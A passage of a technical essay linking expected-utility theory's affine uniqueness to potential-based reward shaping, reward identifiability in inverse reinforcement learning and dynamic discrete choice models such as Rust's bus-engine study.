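If Z is better than G, then G is the prize in the middle, and G is exactly as good as some gamble between Z and B. Writing this equation for both u and v and solving for v(Z) again gives au(Z) + b. If Z is worse than B, the same argument works with B in the middle. Conversely, the average of au + b is a times the average of u, plus b, so every positive affine transformation preserves the ranking. (In a Markov decision process the return of a history plays the part of u, and a related theorem connects its affine changes with shaping.)

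The proof uses a person's choices among many gambles. A single choice of 49 dollars over the coin toss reveals much less about the person's utility function, because money raised to any positive power below about 0.97 predicts the same choice. As with the shopper's two purchases, a few observed choices leave a larger class of possible utility functions than the theorem does.

The clause also applies only to utilities that we intend to average. We can rank the square-root person's gambles by the sure sum that this person finds as good as each one. That sum is the square of the gamble's average utility, so it puts gambles in the right order, and for a sure prize it is the number of dollars. So we can use the plain dollar function for this person's sure prizes after all, provided that we value gambles by some rule other than averaging it. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal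 utility*, call utility of this kind relatively cardinal, meaning unique up to a positive affine transformation for a given format of representation. They think that much of the post-war argument about the theorem arose because people missed this qualification.

### Which conclusions depend on the scale

A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the person considers as good as the gamble, and its risk premium is the amount by which its average payoff exceeds that sum. The second row of the table is a positive affine transformation of the first, while the other two rows are monotone but not affine transformations of it.

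| Utility of x dollars | Sure 49 dollars | Coin toss, 0 or 100 dollars | Choice | Certainty equivalent of the coin toss | −u″/u′ at 49 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 7 | 5 | sure sum | 25 | 1/98 |
| 3√x − 20 | 1 | −5 | sure sum | 25 | 1/98 |
| x | 49 | 50 | coin toss | 50 | 0 |
| x² | 2,401 | 5,000 | coin toss | 70.71 | −1/49 |

Under both of the first two functions the risk premium is 25 dollars, or half of the average payoff. The last column holds the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, which Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt introduced as a measure of risk aversion. It is positive where the utility curve is concave and negative where it is convex. If v = F(u), then

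−v″/v′ = −u″/u′ − [F″(u)/F′(u)]u′

and the extra term vanishes when F is affine, because F″ is then zero. When F squares the square root, the extra term is 1/(2x), which cancels the original coefficient exactly and leaves the zero in the third row. Shoppers' purchases could not determine the sign of utility's second derivative, but choices between gambles can.

The coefficient also lets us compare people whose utilities have no common unit. Fishburn states the main result, that three conditions on utility functions u and u* are equivalent: the coefficient of u* is at least as high as that of u at every level of wealth, u* is an increasing concave function of u, and u* gives at least as large a risk premium as u for every gamble. We can therefore call one investor more cautious than another without comparing their satisfaction.

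Some advice doesn't require knowing a person's utility function even up to an affine transformation. Machina considers replacing one large nuclear plant with two small ones, which roughly doubles the chance of an accident but reduces the damage each accident does. For a given loss L, if the accident probability p doubles, so does the reduction in p needed to offset a slightly larger L. This holds for every increasing utility function, though the size of the reduction depends on the function.

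Absolute utility levels depend on which function in the affine class is used. The coin toss has a utility of 5 in the first row and −5 in the second, so an adviser who warned clients off any gamble with negative utility would give the same client opposite advice depending on the function. Ratios of utility differences are the same for every function in the class, so the gain in utility from 0 to 25 dollars always equals the gain from 25 to 100. Economists spent much of the 1950s arguing about what that equality means.

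### Strength of preference or attitude to risk?

Daniel Bernoulli took utility to be a person's subjective value for wealth, independent of any gamble. Fishburn contrasts two ways of finding the sum halfway in utility between 0 and 100 dollars. In Bernoulli's approach, you look for the sum x such that you prefer 100 to x exactly as strongly as you prefer x to 0. Fishburn supposes the answer is 40 dollars. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach, you look for the sure sum that you like as much as a coin toss between 0 and 100 dollars, which might be 25. Both methods give a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformations and ranks more money above less, but the two functions need not have the same shape.

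Many economists treated the two as the same. They had only recently removed measurable utility from the theory of demand, and the theorem seemed to bring it back. According to Baccelli and Mongin, some economists thought the theorem had restored the old utility, some that it had produced a new cardinal utility, and some that the result was still ordinal. Fishburn blames the confusion on the word "utility", which had long been associated with satisfaction, and on von Neumann and Morgenstern's terse presentation. Because misleading statements were still appearing decades later, *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* (Fishburn, 1989) went back to the original passages.

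Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, early supporters of the theory, wanted it for prediction. Starmer quotes what their 1948 article said about Alfred Marshall, who had given up utility maximisation for risky choices because diminishing marginal utility implies that nobody would accept a fair bet. Friedman and Savage replied that Marshall did not have to give it up, since the analysis of riskless choice never required diminishing marginal utility. They drew a utility curve with both concave and convex stretches, so that one person could buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They claimed that people choose as if they consulted such a curve, not that anyone actually does. They held that only the accuracy of its predictions could test this claim. On this view, a convex stretch summarises when someone gambles, and each extra dollar in that range need not bring more satisfaction than the last.

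The confusion took about a decade to clear up, and Fishburn credits several expositors, including Jacob Marschak in 1950 and Robert Strotz in 1953. William Baumol contributed *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal* in 1958. In a passage that Econlib reproduces, he promised to show that the index was "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense. Both adjectives in the title are right. The index is cardinal because only affine changes preserve it within the expected-utility format, and ordinal because a ranking of gambles is the only evidence behind it.

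The clearest argument against reading the numbers as strength of preference came from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between y and x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x), and so u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

The second inequality is a rearrangement of the first, and no axiom in the theory is about strength of preference, so the inequality does not show that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. Baccelli and Mongin accept this argument. They say that utility differences could represent differences in preference as well as attitudes to risk, but only with further axioms, which someone would have to defend.

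The philosopher Patrick Suppes, by contrast, treated choices between gambles as evidence of degrees of preference. With Donald Davidson and Sidney Siegel, he tried to measure utility differences in an experiment published in 1957. They needed an event with two equally likely results that subjects did not care about in themselves, but subjects seemed to have preferences between heads and tails and between odd and even numbers. They eventually used a die with the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on its faces and offered stakes of a few cents. The data did not settle whether expected utility described the choices. Even a clear success would not have answered Luce and Raiffa, since it would have confirmed only the ranking of gambles.

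Suppes had a second idea, which Baccelli and Mongin find more promising and which involves no gambles. Suppose someone who owns a toaster and a floor waxer can trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. The trade they choose shows which improvement they prefer. Pareto had discussed the same ranking of transitions, but with introspection as the evidence instead of choices. A sceptic can reply that the person is choosing between two pairs of appliances, a waffle iron with a waxer or a toaster with a blender. Reading the choice as a comparison of improvements then requires assuming that satisfaction adds up across goods, which ordinary purchases could not establish.

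An adviser choosing gambles for a client can ignore this dispute, but it matters to someone judging how much the client would welcome different gifts. Suppose a friend can give the client either 25 dollars on a day when they have nothing or 75 dollars on a day when they have 25, and wants to pick the more welcome gift. The client's choices between gambles imply that the two gifts add equal utility. But if 40 dollars is the client's halfway point in satisfaction between having nothing and having 100 dollars, the second gift is more welcome, and no record of their gambling would reveal this. John Harsanyi's use of expected utility to argue for adding up people's utilities meets the same difficulty on a larger scale.

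Some leading theorists of risk wanted to keep the two kinds of utility separate. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) cites Savage's 1954 warning against confusing the new utility with the riskless kind, and Arrow's 1951 claim that measurable utility under certainty has no meaning. The French economist Maurice Allais disagreed, holding that satisfaction has its own cardinal scale and that people's attitudes to risk involve more than the shape of that scale.

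### When people violate independence

In 1952 Friedman and Savage argued that the appeal of the axioms is indirect evidence that people obey them. Starmer objects that someone can endorse a principle and still not follow it. Allais supplied the best-known example. The first choice is between 1 million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 1 million and a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Machina reports that people most often take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second.

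No expected-utility function fits both answers, so there is none to identify up to an affine transformation. To see this, set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 5 million at 1, which we can do because positive affine transformations preserve preferences between gambles, and let m be the utility of 1 million. The first answer requires m > 0.10 + 0.89m, so m must be above 10/11. The second requires 0.10 > 0.11m, so m must be below 10/11.

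Savage gave the usual pair of answers when first shown the problem, then decided on reflection that they were a mistake. But Machina cites three experiments in which subjects read arguments for and against the expected-utility answers, and none found a predominant net shift towards those answers.

An analyst has more trouble when a person's choices look consistent with expected utility but follow another rule. Ann maximises the average square root of money. Bob values each dollar equally but is pessimistic about chances. He values a two-prize gamble at the worse prize plus the gap between the prizes multiplied by the square of the probability of the better one. This is a simple case of rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed in 1982 as "anticipated utility". A gamble that pays x dollars with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is worth p²x dollars to both Ann and Bob. An analyst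 who offers only gambles of this kind cannot tell them apart, because the square-root function fits both sets of choices perfectly.

Ann and Bob now choose between a sure 50 dollars and a coin toss that pays 25 or 100. The coin toss is worth 56.25 dollars to Ann, so she takes it. It is worth 25 + ¼ × 75 = 43.75 dollars to Bob, so he takes the 50. The analyst's function wrongly predicts Bob's choice, as does every positive affine transformation of it. If the analyst had used Machina's procedure on Bob, this coin toss would have given 43.75 dollars a utility of ¾. A 75 per cent chance of 100 dollars would have given 56.25 dollars the same utility, but no increasing function can assign the same utility to two different amounts.

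Bob's utility for money is a straight line, so his Arrow–Pratt coefficient is zero, yet he would give up 25 dollars of average payoff to avoid the coin toss between 0 and 100. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* argues that we need a more general measure once we stop assuming the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Under rank-dependent utility, sufficiently rich choices again determine utility up to a positive affine transformation, but utility is now part of a different formula, which also weights probabilities, and the choices reveal those weights too. Peter Wakker has used this separation of utility from probability weighting to revive a position close to Allais's, in which utility measures the value of outcomes and the weights represent a separate attitude to risk. Some of Fishburn's theories go further and allow cyclic preferences. If a person's preferences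 contain a cycle, no function can rank the gambles to match them, so not even an ordinal utility exists.

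## An agent planning in the environment where its reward was learned

In a Markov decision process, choosing a policy means choosing a gamble, because each policy gives every possible history some probability. The best policy has the highest average return. The gambler's theorem therefore also applies here, with histories as the prizes and returns as their utilities. But many different sets of step rewards produce the same returns.

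Suppose an engineer infers a reward function from someone's behaviour and gives it to an agent that plans in the same environment, with the same states, transition dynamics and discount factor. Other reward functions would have fitted the data equally well. Whether this matters depends on which changes to the step rewards can alter the best policy. Researchers who were deliberately changing rewards gave the first general answer to that question.

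### The bicycle that rode in circles

Ng and colleagues took one of their examples of a harmful bonus from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal.

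A simpler version has four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If an engineer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward, the agent earns 2 by moving forward and still loses 1 by moving back. It now gains 1 from every round trip, and enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal. If the engineer also deducts 3 for every move back, the agent loses 2 on a round trip, as it did before the bonus. The bonus is now potential-based, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions.

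Engineers who ask language models to write reward functions can have the same problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus given at every step can favour long episodes or delay the end of the task. A bonus given once, for reaching a milestone, cannot accumulate but can still change which history is best.

### Why shaping leaves the best policy alone

Take a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Shaping adds γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) to the reward of step t, and the return multiplies that step's reward by γᵗ. Over the whole history, shaping therefore adds

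[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the history ends in a terminal state, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero because γᵀ does, as long as Φ is bounded. In both cases shaping lowers the return by exactly Φ(s₀).

This holds for each history separately, so it doesn't matter how random the environment or the policy is. For a given starting state, shaping subtracts the same amount from every policy's expected return, so it preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between them. A policy that falls short of the best by 0.1 under the shaped reward also falls short by 0.1 under the original.

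Ng and colleagues proved the theorem by another route. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available to an agent that starts in state s with action a. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which Q(s, a) equals the expected reward of the step plus γ times the best value available in the next state. If we subtract Φ(s) from both sides and rearrange, we get the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with the solution

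Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every action available in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays best.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn shaping reward when rewards are discounted, contrary to how people sometimes explain the result. If γ is 0.9 and every state except the terminal one has a potential of −10, each step round a loop earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. An agent that loops for ever therefore earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that ends the episode at once also earns 10, in a single step, because the potential rises from −10 to 0. Looping has no advantage because every other history earns the same total.

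### Step rewards and returns

Suppose an agent in state s₀ has two actions. "Short" gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. "Long" gives 0 and leads to s₁, where the only available action gives 4 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, "long" is better because its return is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, compared with 3 for "short". The table shows two changes to these rewards.

| | Short | Long | Last step, from s₁ | Return of short | Return of long | Best action |
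|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | long |
| Shaped, with Φ(s₁) = 5 and Φ = 0 elsewhere | 3 | 4.5 | −1 | 3 | 3.6 | long |
| Last reward cut to 3.2 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.88 | short |

Shaping moves the last step's reward from best of the three to worst, and that of the long route's first step from worst to best, but it leaves both returns unchanged. Cutting the original last reward to 3.2 is a monotone transformation of the step rewards, since it keeps their order (3.2 > 3 > 0), but it makes short the better action. Neither class of transformations therefore contains the other, and only shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best action when applied to the step rewards of an agent that plans.

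Unlike the shopper, who compares whole baskets, an agent adds rewards across steps, so its choice depends on the rewards' relative sizes.

### Endings and time limits

The proof requires the potential to be zero in terminal states. Suppose instead that the end of the episode has a potential of 10 and the other two states have a potential of 0. The short route now gives a reward of 3 + 9 = 12. The last step of the long route gives 13, or 11.7 after discounting, so the agent switches to the short route. The remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) is no longer zero, and it is larger for histories that end sooner. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits the condition for finite episodes to a 2017 paper by Grześ on shaping in episodic tasks.

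The condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward is sometimes safe. In a process that never ends, adding k to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. In a process that can end, the potential must be zero in the terminal states, so adding k is no longer a case of shaping and may change the best policy, as it did for the commuter.

A time limit that cuts off an episode in an ordinary state also leaves a remainder. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. The remainder in that task is at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential, but a shorter limit or a discount factor closer to 1 would make it larger. Without discounting, the remainder would not shrink, so Ng and colleagues assume in that case that every policy eventually reaches an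 end state.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Conversely, Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus is not potential-based, there are transition dynamics and a reward function for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

The short and long routes show why. Let the bonus be f₁ for the single step of short, and f₂ and then f₃ for the two steps of long. It adds f₁ to the return of short and f₂ + 0.9f₃ to the return of long. If these amounts are equal, the bonus is potential-based, with Φ(s₀) = −f₁ and Φ(s₁) = −f₃. If they are unequal, the bonus adds more to one route, say 1 more to short. We can then choose rewards that make long better by ½, and the bonus will reverse the choice. In the general proof, we find a place where an equality of this kind fails and build an environment around it.

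The theorem covers bonuses chosen without knowing the environment or the reward. Doubling every reward is also safe, but as a bonus it means adding the reward to itself, which requires knowing the reward. An engineer who knows the environment and the rewards has much more freedom in choosing a bonus. With the original rewards, adding 0.5 to the reward for short is harmless, because 3.5 is still less than 3.6.

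### How shaping changes learning

A program that already knew its environment could compute the best policy and would gain nothing from shaping, but one that learns by trial and error may gain a lot. Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that each attempt to move toward the goal gains about 0.8 of a square, so a square at distance d from the goal has a value of about −d/0.8. They used this estimate as the potential in one run and half of it in another. On a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Shaping sped up learning on both grids.

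The ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy. For the original short and long rewards, Φ(s₀) = 3.6 and Φ(s₁) = 4. With this shaping, the short route gives a reward of −0.6, and each step of the long route gives 0. An agent that looked only one step ahead would choose correctly, because any mistake immediately gives a negative reward. But an engineer who knew these values would already have solved the problem, so in practice the potential is a guess.

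Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning algorithms, a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of action values come from the potential. The two learners also behave identically under a broad category of rules for choosing actions. The potential is therefore, in effect, an initial guess about action values, and it adds no information about what the agent should want.

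*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its potentials from a language model, concedes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount and steer exploration away from useful states. Even a sensible potential can mislead the learner. In the navigation task, one potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to lie between −1 and 0. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns a shaping bonus of at most 0.12. Stepping into lava there ends the episode, and the rule that protects the optimal policy sets the potential to 0 at the end of an episode. The potential therefore jumps from −0.5 to 0, and the learner immediately gets a bonus of 0.5 for dying. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted bonus, so only the reward for the task itself distinguishes them, and a learner that has never reached the goal has not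 yet received that reward.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. The engineer can therefore improve a poor guess at the potential as training goes on.

### What different kinds of data reveal

So far the engineer has known the reward. If the engineer has to infer it from data, more than one reward may fit, and Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards fit the usual kinds of data. In the table, x, y and z are the unknown rewards for short, long and the last step. Their true values are 3, 0 and 4. The data are unlimited, and where choices are noisy, the observer knows the noise setting.

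| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect | What the data show about x, y and z | Enough to plan in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions are optimal | any change that keeps the same actions optimal | y + 0.9z > x | yes |
| Frequencies of soft-optimal choices | shaping and S′-redistribution | y + 0.9z − x = 0.6 | yes |
| Noiseless ranking of partial histories | positive scaling, and in some environments every monotone change that keeps zero at zero | y = 0 and 0 < x < 0.9z | not always |
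| Noisy comparisons of partial histories | none | x = 3, y = 0, z = 4 | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | shaping with equal potential at all starting states | y + 0.9z − x = 0.6 | yes |
| Ranking of lotteries over complete histories | the same, and positive scaling | y + 0.9z > x | yes |

Rewards for steps that can never happen are also free to vary, except where the data or the decision somehow concern them.

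The first row is Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues. A reward R₂ keeps the same actions optimal as R₁ exactly when some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ is the value function of R₂. We can choose it freely and then set the rewards so that the right actions attain it and the rest fall short by any amount. The agent's choice of long is therefore consistent with a reward of 3 for short, and equally with −1,000. A planner tolerates all of this ambiguity, because every reward in the class recommends the same actions.

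The theorem assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. Without this assumption, an action that the demonstrator never takes might be just as good as the others, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noticed this problem in 2000. If an engineer makes the assumption and it is false, the damage is small, because the learned reward may treat an optimal action as inferior but won't make a bad action optimal. But an observer who sees only the demonstrator's histories learns almost nothing about the rewards in states the demonstrator never visits, except that they were not high enough to make visiting worthwhile.

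Soft-optimal behaviour reveals more about the reward. At the standard noise setting, the agent takes long about 65 per cent of the time, and an observer can calculate from this probability that long is worth exactly 0.6 more than short. Theorem 3.3 shows that soft-optimal behaviour determines the reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution. Exponential choice probabilities stay the same only if the values of all the actions in a state change by the same amount, and shaping shifts them this way in each state. In the example, each action has only one possible outcome, so there is nothing to redistribute. The observer has one equation for three unknown rewards, and the two missing numbers are the potentials of s₀ and s₁. The theorem covers two common models of soft-optimal choice, one in which the agent evaluates each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, and one in which it allows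 for its own later randomness.

Comparisons are a different kind of evidence. An engineer shows a person two histories, or parts of histories, and asks which is better. If the person is noisy in the exponential way, comparing a single step with no step at all gives the reward of that step. With p as the probability of preferring the step and β as the noise setting, the reward is

R = (1/β) ln[p/(1 − p)]

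With β = 1, the person would prefer the last step of the long route to nothing 98 per cent of the time if its reward is 4, but only 27 per cent if its reward is the shaped value of −1. These comparisons can therefore distinguish rewards that no demonstration could. The result depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. It also requires people to judge each step by its own reward alone, which someone fails to do if they prefer the first step of the long route because it leads to a reward of 4.

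A person who ranks all partial histories without mistakes reveals only an order, and Theorem 3.10 gives limits on what remains unknown. Positive scaling of the reward is always undetectable, and in some environments it is the only undetectable change. Suppose one action has a reward of 1, another has a reward of 1 + γ, and the agent can repeat either. The person is then indifferent between taking the second action once and the first action twice, and this tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. At the other extreme, if the first step has a positive reward and every later step has a reward of zero, any positive number for the first step gives the same ranking. In every environment, though, the ranking shows which steps have positive rewards, because the person can compare each step with doing nothing.

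### Why a ranking of histories is not enough

In an environment without chance, an agent can bring about any available history, so a ranking of complete histories is enough for it to choose its actions. Cutting the last reward from 4 to 3.2 changed the best action, but it also changed the ranking by moving the long history below the short one.

Now suppose the last step from s₁ gives a reward of 8 half of the time and nothing otherwise. The average is still 4, so long is still better than short, by 3.6 to 3. The possible complete histories have returns of 7.2, 3 and 0. If that reward were 6 instead of 8, the returns would be 5.4, 3 and 0, and a noiseless person would rank both complete and partial histories exactly as before. But long would have an expected return of only 2.7, so the agent should take short. The engineer, like the travel agent with the ticket to Bangkok, therefore cannot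 determine the right action from noiseless comparisons, however many there are.

The gambler's remedy was to rank gambles as well as prizes. Here that means asking the person to compare lotteries over histories, such as the short history for certain against a 50% chance of each of the two long ones. Theorem 3.12 gives what these comparisons leave undetermined, and its proof combines the gambler's theorem with the telescoping sum.

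By the gambler's theorem, two return functions G and G′ rank all lotteries over histories in the same way exactly when G′ = aG + b, with a positive. Multiplying every reward by a takes care of the first constant. It remains to find which changes of reward subtract the same amount k from every complete history. Shaping with potential k at every starting state does so, by the telescoping sum. To see that nothing else does, take any state s that the agent can reach, and compare two histories that share the same steps up to s and then diverge. Both returns fall by k, and the shared steps contribute equally to the fall in each. The return from s onwards must therefore fall by the same amount on both continuations. Call this amount Φ(s). It equals k at a starting state and zero at a terminal one. The reward for a step from s to s′ is the return from s onwards minus γ times the return from s′ onwards.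 If we write H and H′ for these two returns under the original reward, the new reward is

R′(s, a, s′) = [H − Φ(s)] − γ[H′ − Φ(s′)] = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is shaping.

Shaping therefore corresponds to the gambler's affine ambiguity. It can reverse the order of every step reward, as in the example, yet it only subtracts a constant from the returns. The shopper's monotone ambiguity corresponds to knowing only how complete histories rank. That ranking is enough for an agent that can choose its history, but not for one that can choose only the probabilities of histories.

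Slightly more changes to a reward preserve its ranking of policies than preserve its ranking of lotteries. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. The potentials of the starting states no longer have to be equal, because the policy doesn't affect where the agent starts. S′-redistribution leaves the ranking unchanged because the policy doesn't affect how chance turns out. The commuter, for example, cannot arrange for the train to be on time. But a lottery over histories can include a ride that is certain to be on time, so a person comparing such lotteries would reveal whether punctuality matters.

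All of this assumes an agent that cares only about its average return. If the agent also disliked variable returns, shaping would still preserve its preferences, because it lowers every return from the same start equally and leaves their spread unchanged. S′-redistribution would not, because such an agent would prefer the commuter's ride that always gives a reward of 12 to the one that gives 20 or 4. Skalse and colleagues leave agents of this kind to future work.

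### The values of states

Shaping changes the value of being in a state. Under the original rewards, s₁ is worth 4 and s₀ is worth 3.6. After shaping with Φ(s₁) = 5, s₁ is worth −1 and s₀ is still worth 3.6. An agent already in s₀ takes long under both rewards, but an engineer choosing where to start the agent would pick s₁ under the original rewards and s₀ under the shaped ones. Soft-optimal behaviour is the same under both rewards, so observing it does not reveal which starting state is better.

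Other evidence could remove some of this ambiguity. An observer who somehow knew the true value of every action in every state could rule out shaping, but would still know only the average reward of each action. An observer who knew the return of every complete history could distinguish the return when a train is late from the return when it is punctual, but could not rule out shaping that gives all the starting states zero potential. These two sources cannot be ranked by ambiguity, because each leaves open something the other rules out.

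### Recent forms of the identification theorem

Research in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on soft-optimal behaviour. Most of it lets the reward depend on the state and action but not on the next state, which leaves no room for S′-redistribution. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the whole class of compatible rewards in one formula:

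R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + f(s) − γE[f(S′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, λ is the amount of noise, and f is any suitably well-behaved function of the state that equals zero where the process ends. The compatible rewards are exactly those given by some choice of f. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* points out that the simplest of them is the logarithm of the policy. In the example, it assigns −1.04 to short, −0.44 to long and 0 to the last step. None of these rewards is positive, but they produce the same behaviour as rewards of 3, 0 and 4.

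Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule as their normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows a wider range, such as setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state or fixing the average reward of the available actions. It also proves that comparing two policies in the original environment requires no normalisation, because the difference in their values is the same for every member of the class. Long is better than short by 0.6 under both the log-policy reward and the true reward. The choice of member matters when the transition dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the rewards themselves.

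*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theorem from finite sets of states and actions to very general spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Rewards and potentials may vary from step to step, and the potential must be zero after the last step. Two rewards produce the same distribution of histories exactly when they differ by shaping, ignoring differences on events of probability zero.

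They also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as distance travelled and fuel used. The data then leave undetermined only those changes in the weights that amount to shaping. If no change in the weights does, soft-optimal behaviour identifies every weight. Similarly, an engineer who assumed that short gives a reward of 3 and long gives 0 could work out from the 65 per cent that the last step gives 4. The list of features is an assumption that narrows the possibilities, as additivity was for the shopper's utility, and behaviour in this one environment cannot show whether the list is right.

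## Predicting the response to a subsidy, a tax or a removed option

The planning agent only had to act well in the environment where the engineer had learned its reward. Economists who infer rewards from behaviour usually want to predict what people would do if the payoffs or options changed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for economists to learn from past data how drivers would respond to a lower one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated alternatives. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

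A simulation like this uses inferred payoffs (the economists' word for rewards) to predict behaviour that nobody has observed. If several sets of payoffs fit the observed behaviour equally well, the prediction is safe only where they all give the same one.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The field's standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which studies the decisions of one person, Harold Zurcher, who was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher had to decide when to replace each bus's engine with a rebuilt one. Replacing it early costs money, but waiting raises the running costs and the risk of a breakdown. Zurcher gave Rust about ten years of monthly records on 162 buses, and Rust estimated the model on 104 of them.

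Replacing an engine cost about 8,000 dollars. Rust did not know what Zurcher thought a breakdown cost in lost goodwill, so he inferred it, together with the other running costs, from Zurcher's decisions. A replacement cost about 25 per cent more on the newer buses than on the 1975 ones, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average. Rust concluded that the newer buses' running costs must rise faster with mileage. Engineers normally use known costs to find the best maintenance policy, and Rust described the study as solving the "inverse" problem.

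Some engines lasted only about 83,000 miles and others 387,000. If mileage were all that mattered, Zurcher would have replaced every engine at the same cut-off. Shum points out in *Lecture notes* that a fixed cut-off could not explain replacing one engine at 20,000 miles and keeping another. Rust therefore added a random shock to the payoff of each action, drawn anew each month, which Zurcher sees but the economist doesn't. Zurcher chooses the action with the highest total of payoff, shock and discounted future value. Economists call this kind of model dynamic discrete choice. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in how researchers had processed the data and replicated Rust's twelve original estimates.

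### One model with two names

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produces the same choice probabilities without any shocks. Instead, the agent receives a bonus for being unpredictable, equal to the entropy of its choice probabilities, −Σ p(a) log p(a). This entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are the same if the bonus has a weight of 1 and the shocks follow the usual distribution, the Gumbel, with mean zero and unit scale. Let Q(a) be the value of action a before any shock, including the discounted value of what follows. Gumbel shocks make choice soft-optimal, so the probability that action a has the highest total is

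p(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b)

and the highest total is on average log Σ exp Q(b). With the entropy bonus, the agent chooses probabilities to maximise Σ p(a)Q(a) plus the entropy. The solution is the same formula for p(a), and the maximum is again log Σ exp Q(b). Being in a given state is therefore worth the same in both models. The two models share a Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so the same rewards always lead to the same behaviour.

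The agent choosing between the short route, worth 3, and the long route, worth 3.6, takes the long route 65 per cent of the time in both models. In both, the starting state is worth log(e³ + e^3.6), or 4.04, but the agent's average return is only 3.39. The two accounts explain the remaining 0.65 differently, and no record of behaviour could show which is right. It is the bonus for unpredictability in the machine-learning account, and in the economists' account it is what the agent gains by taking each route when the shocks make it the better one.

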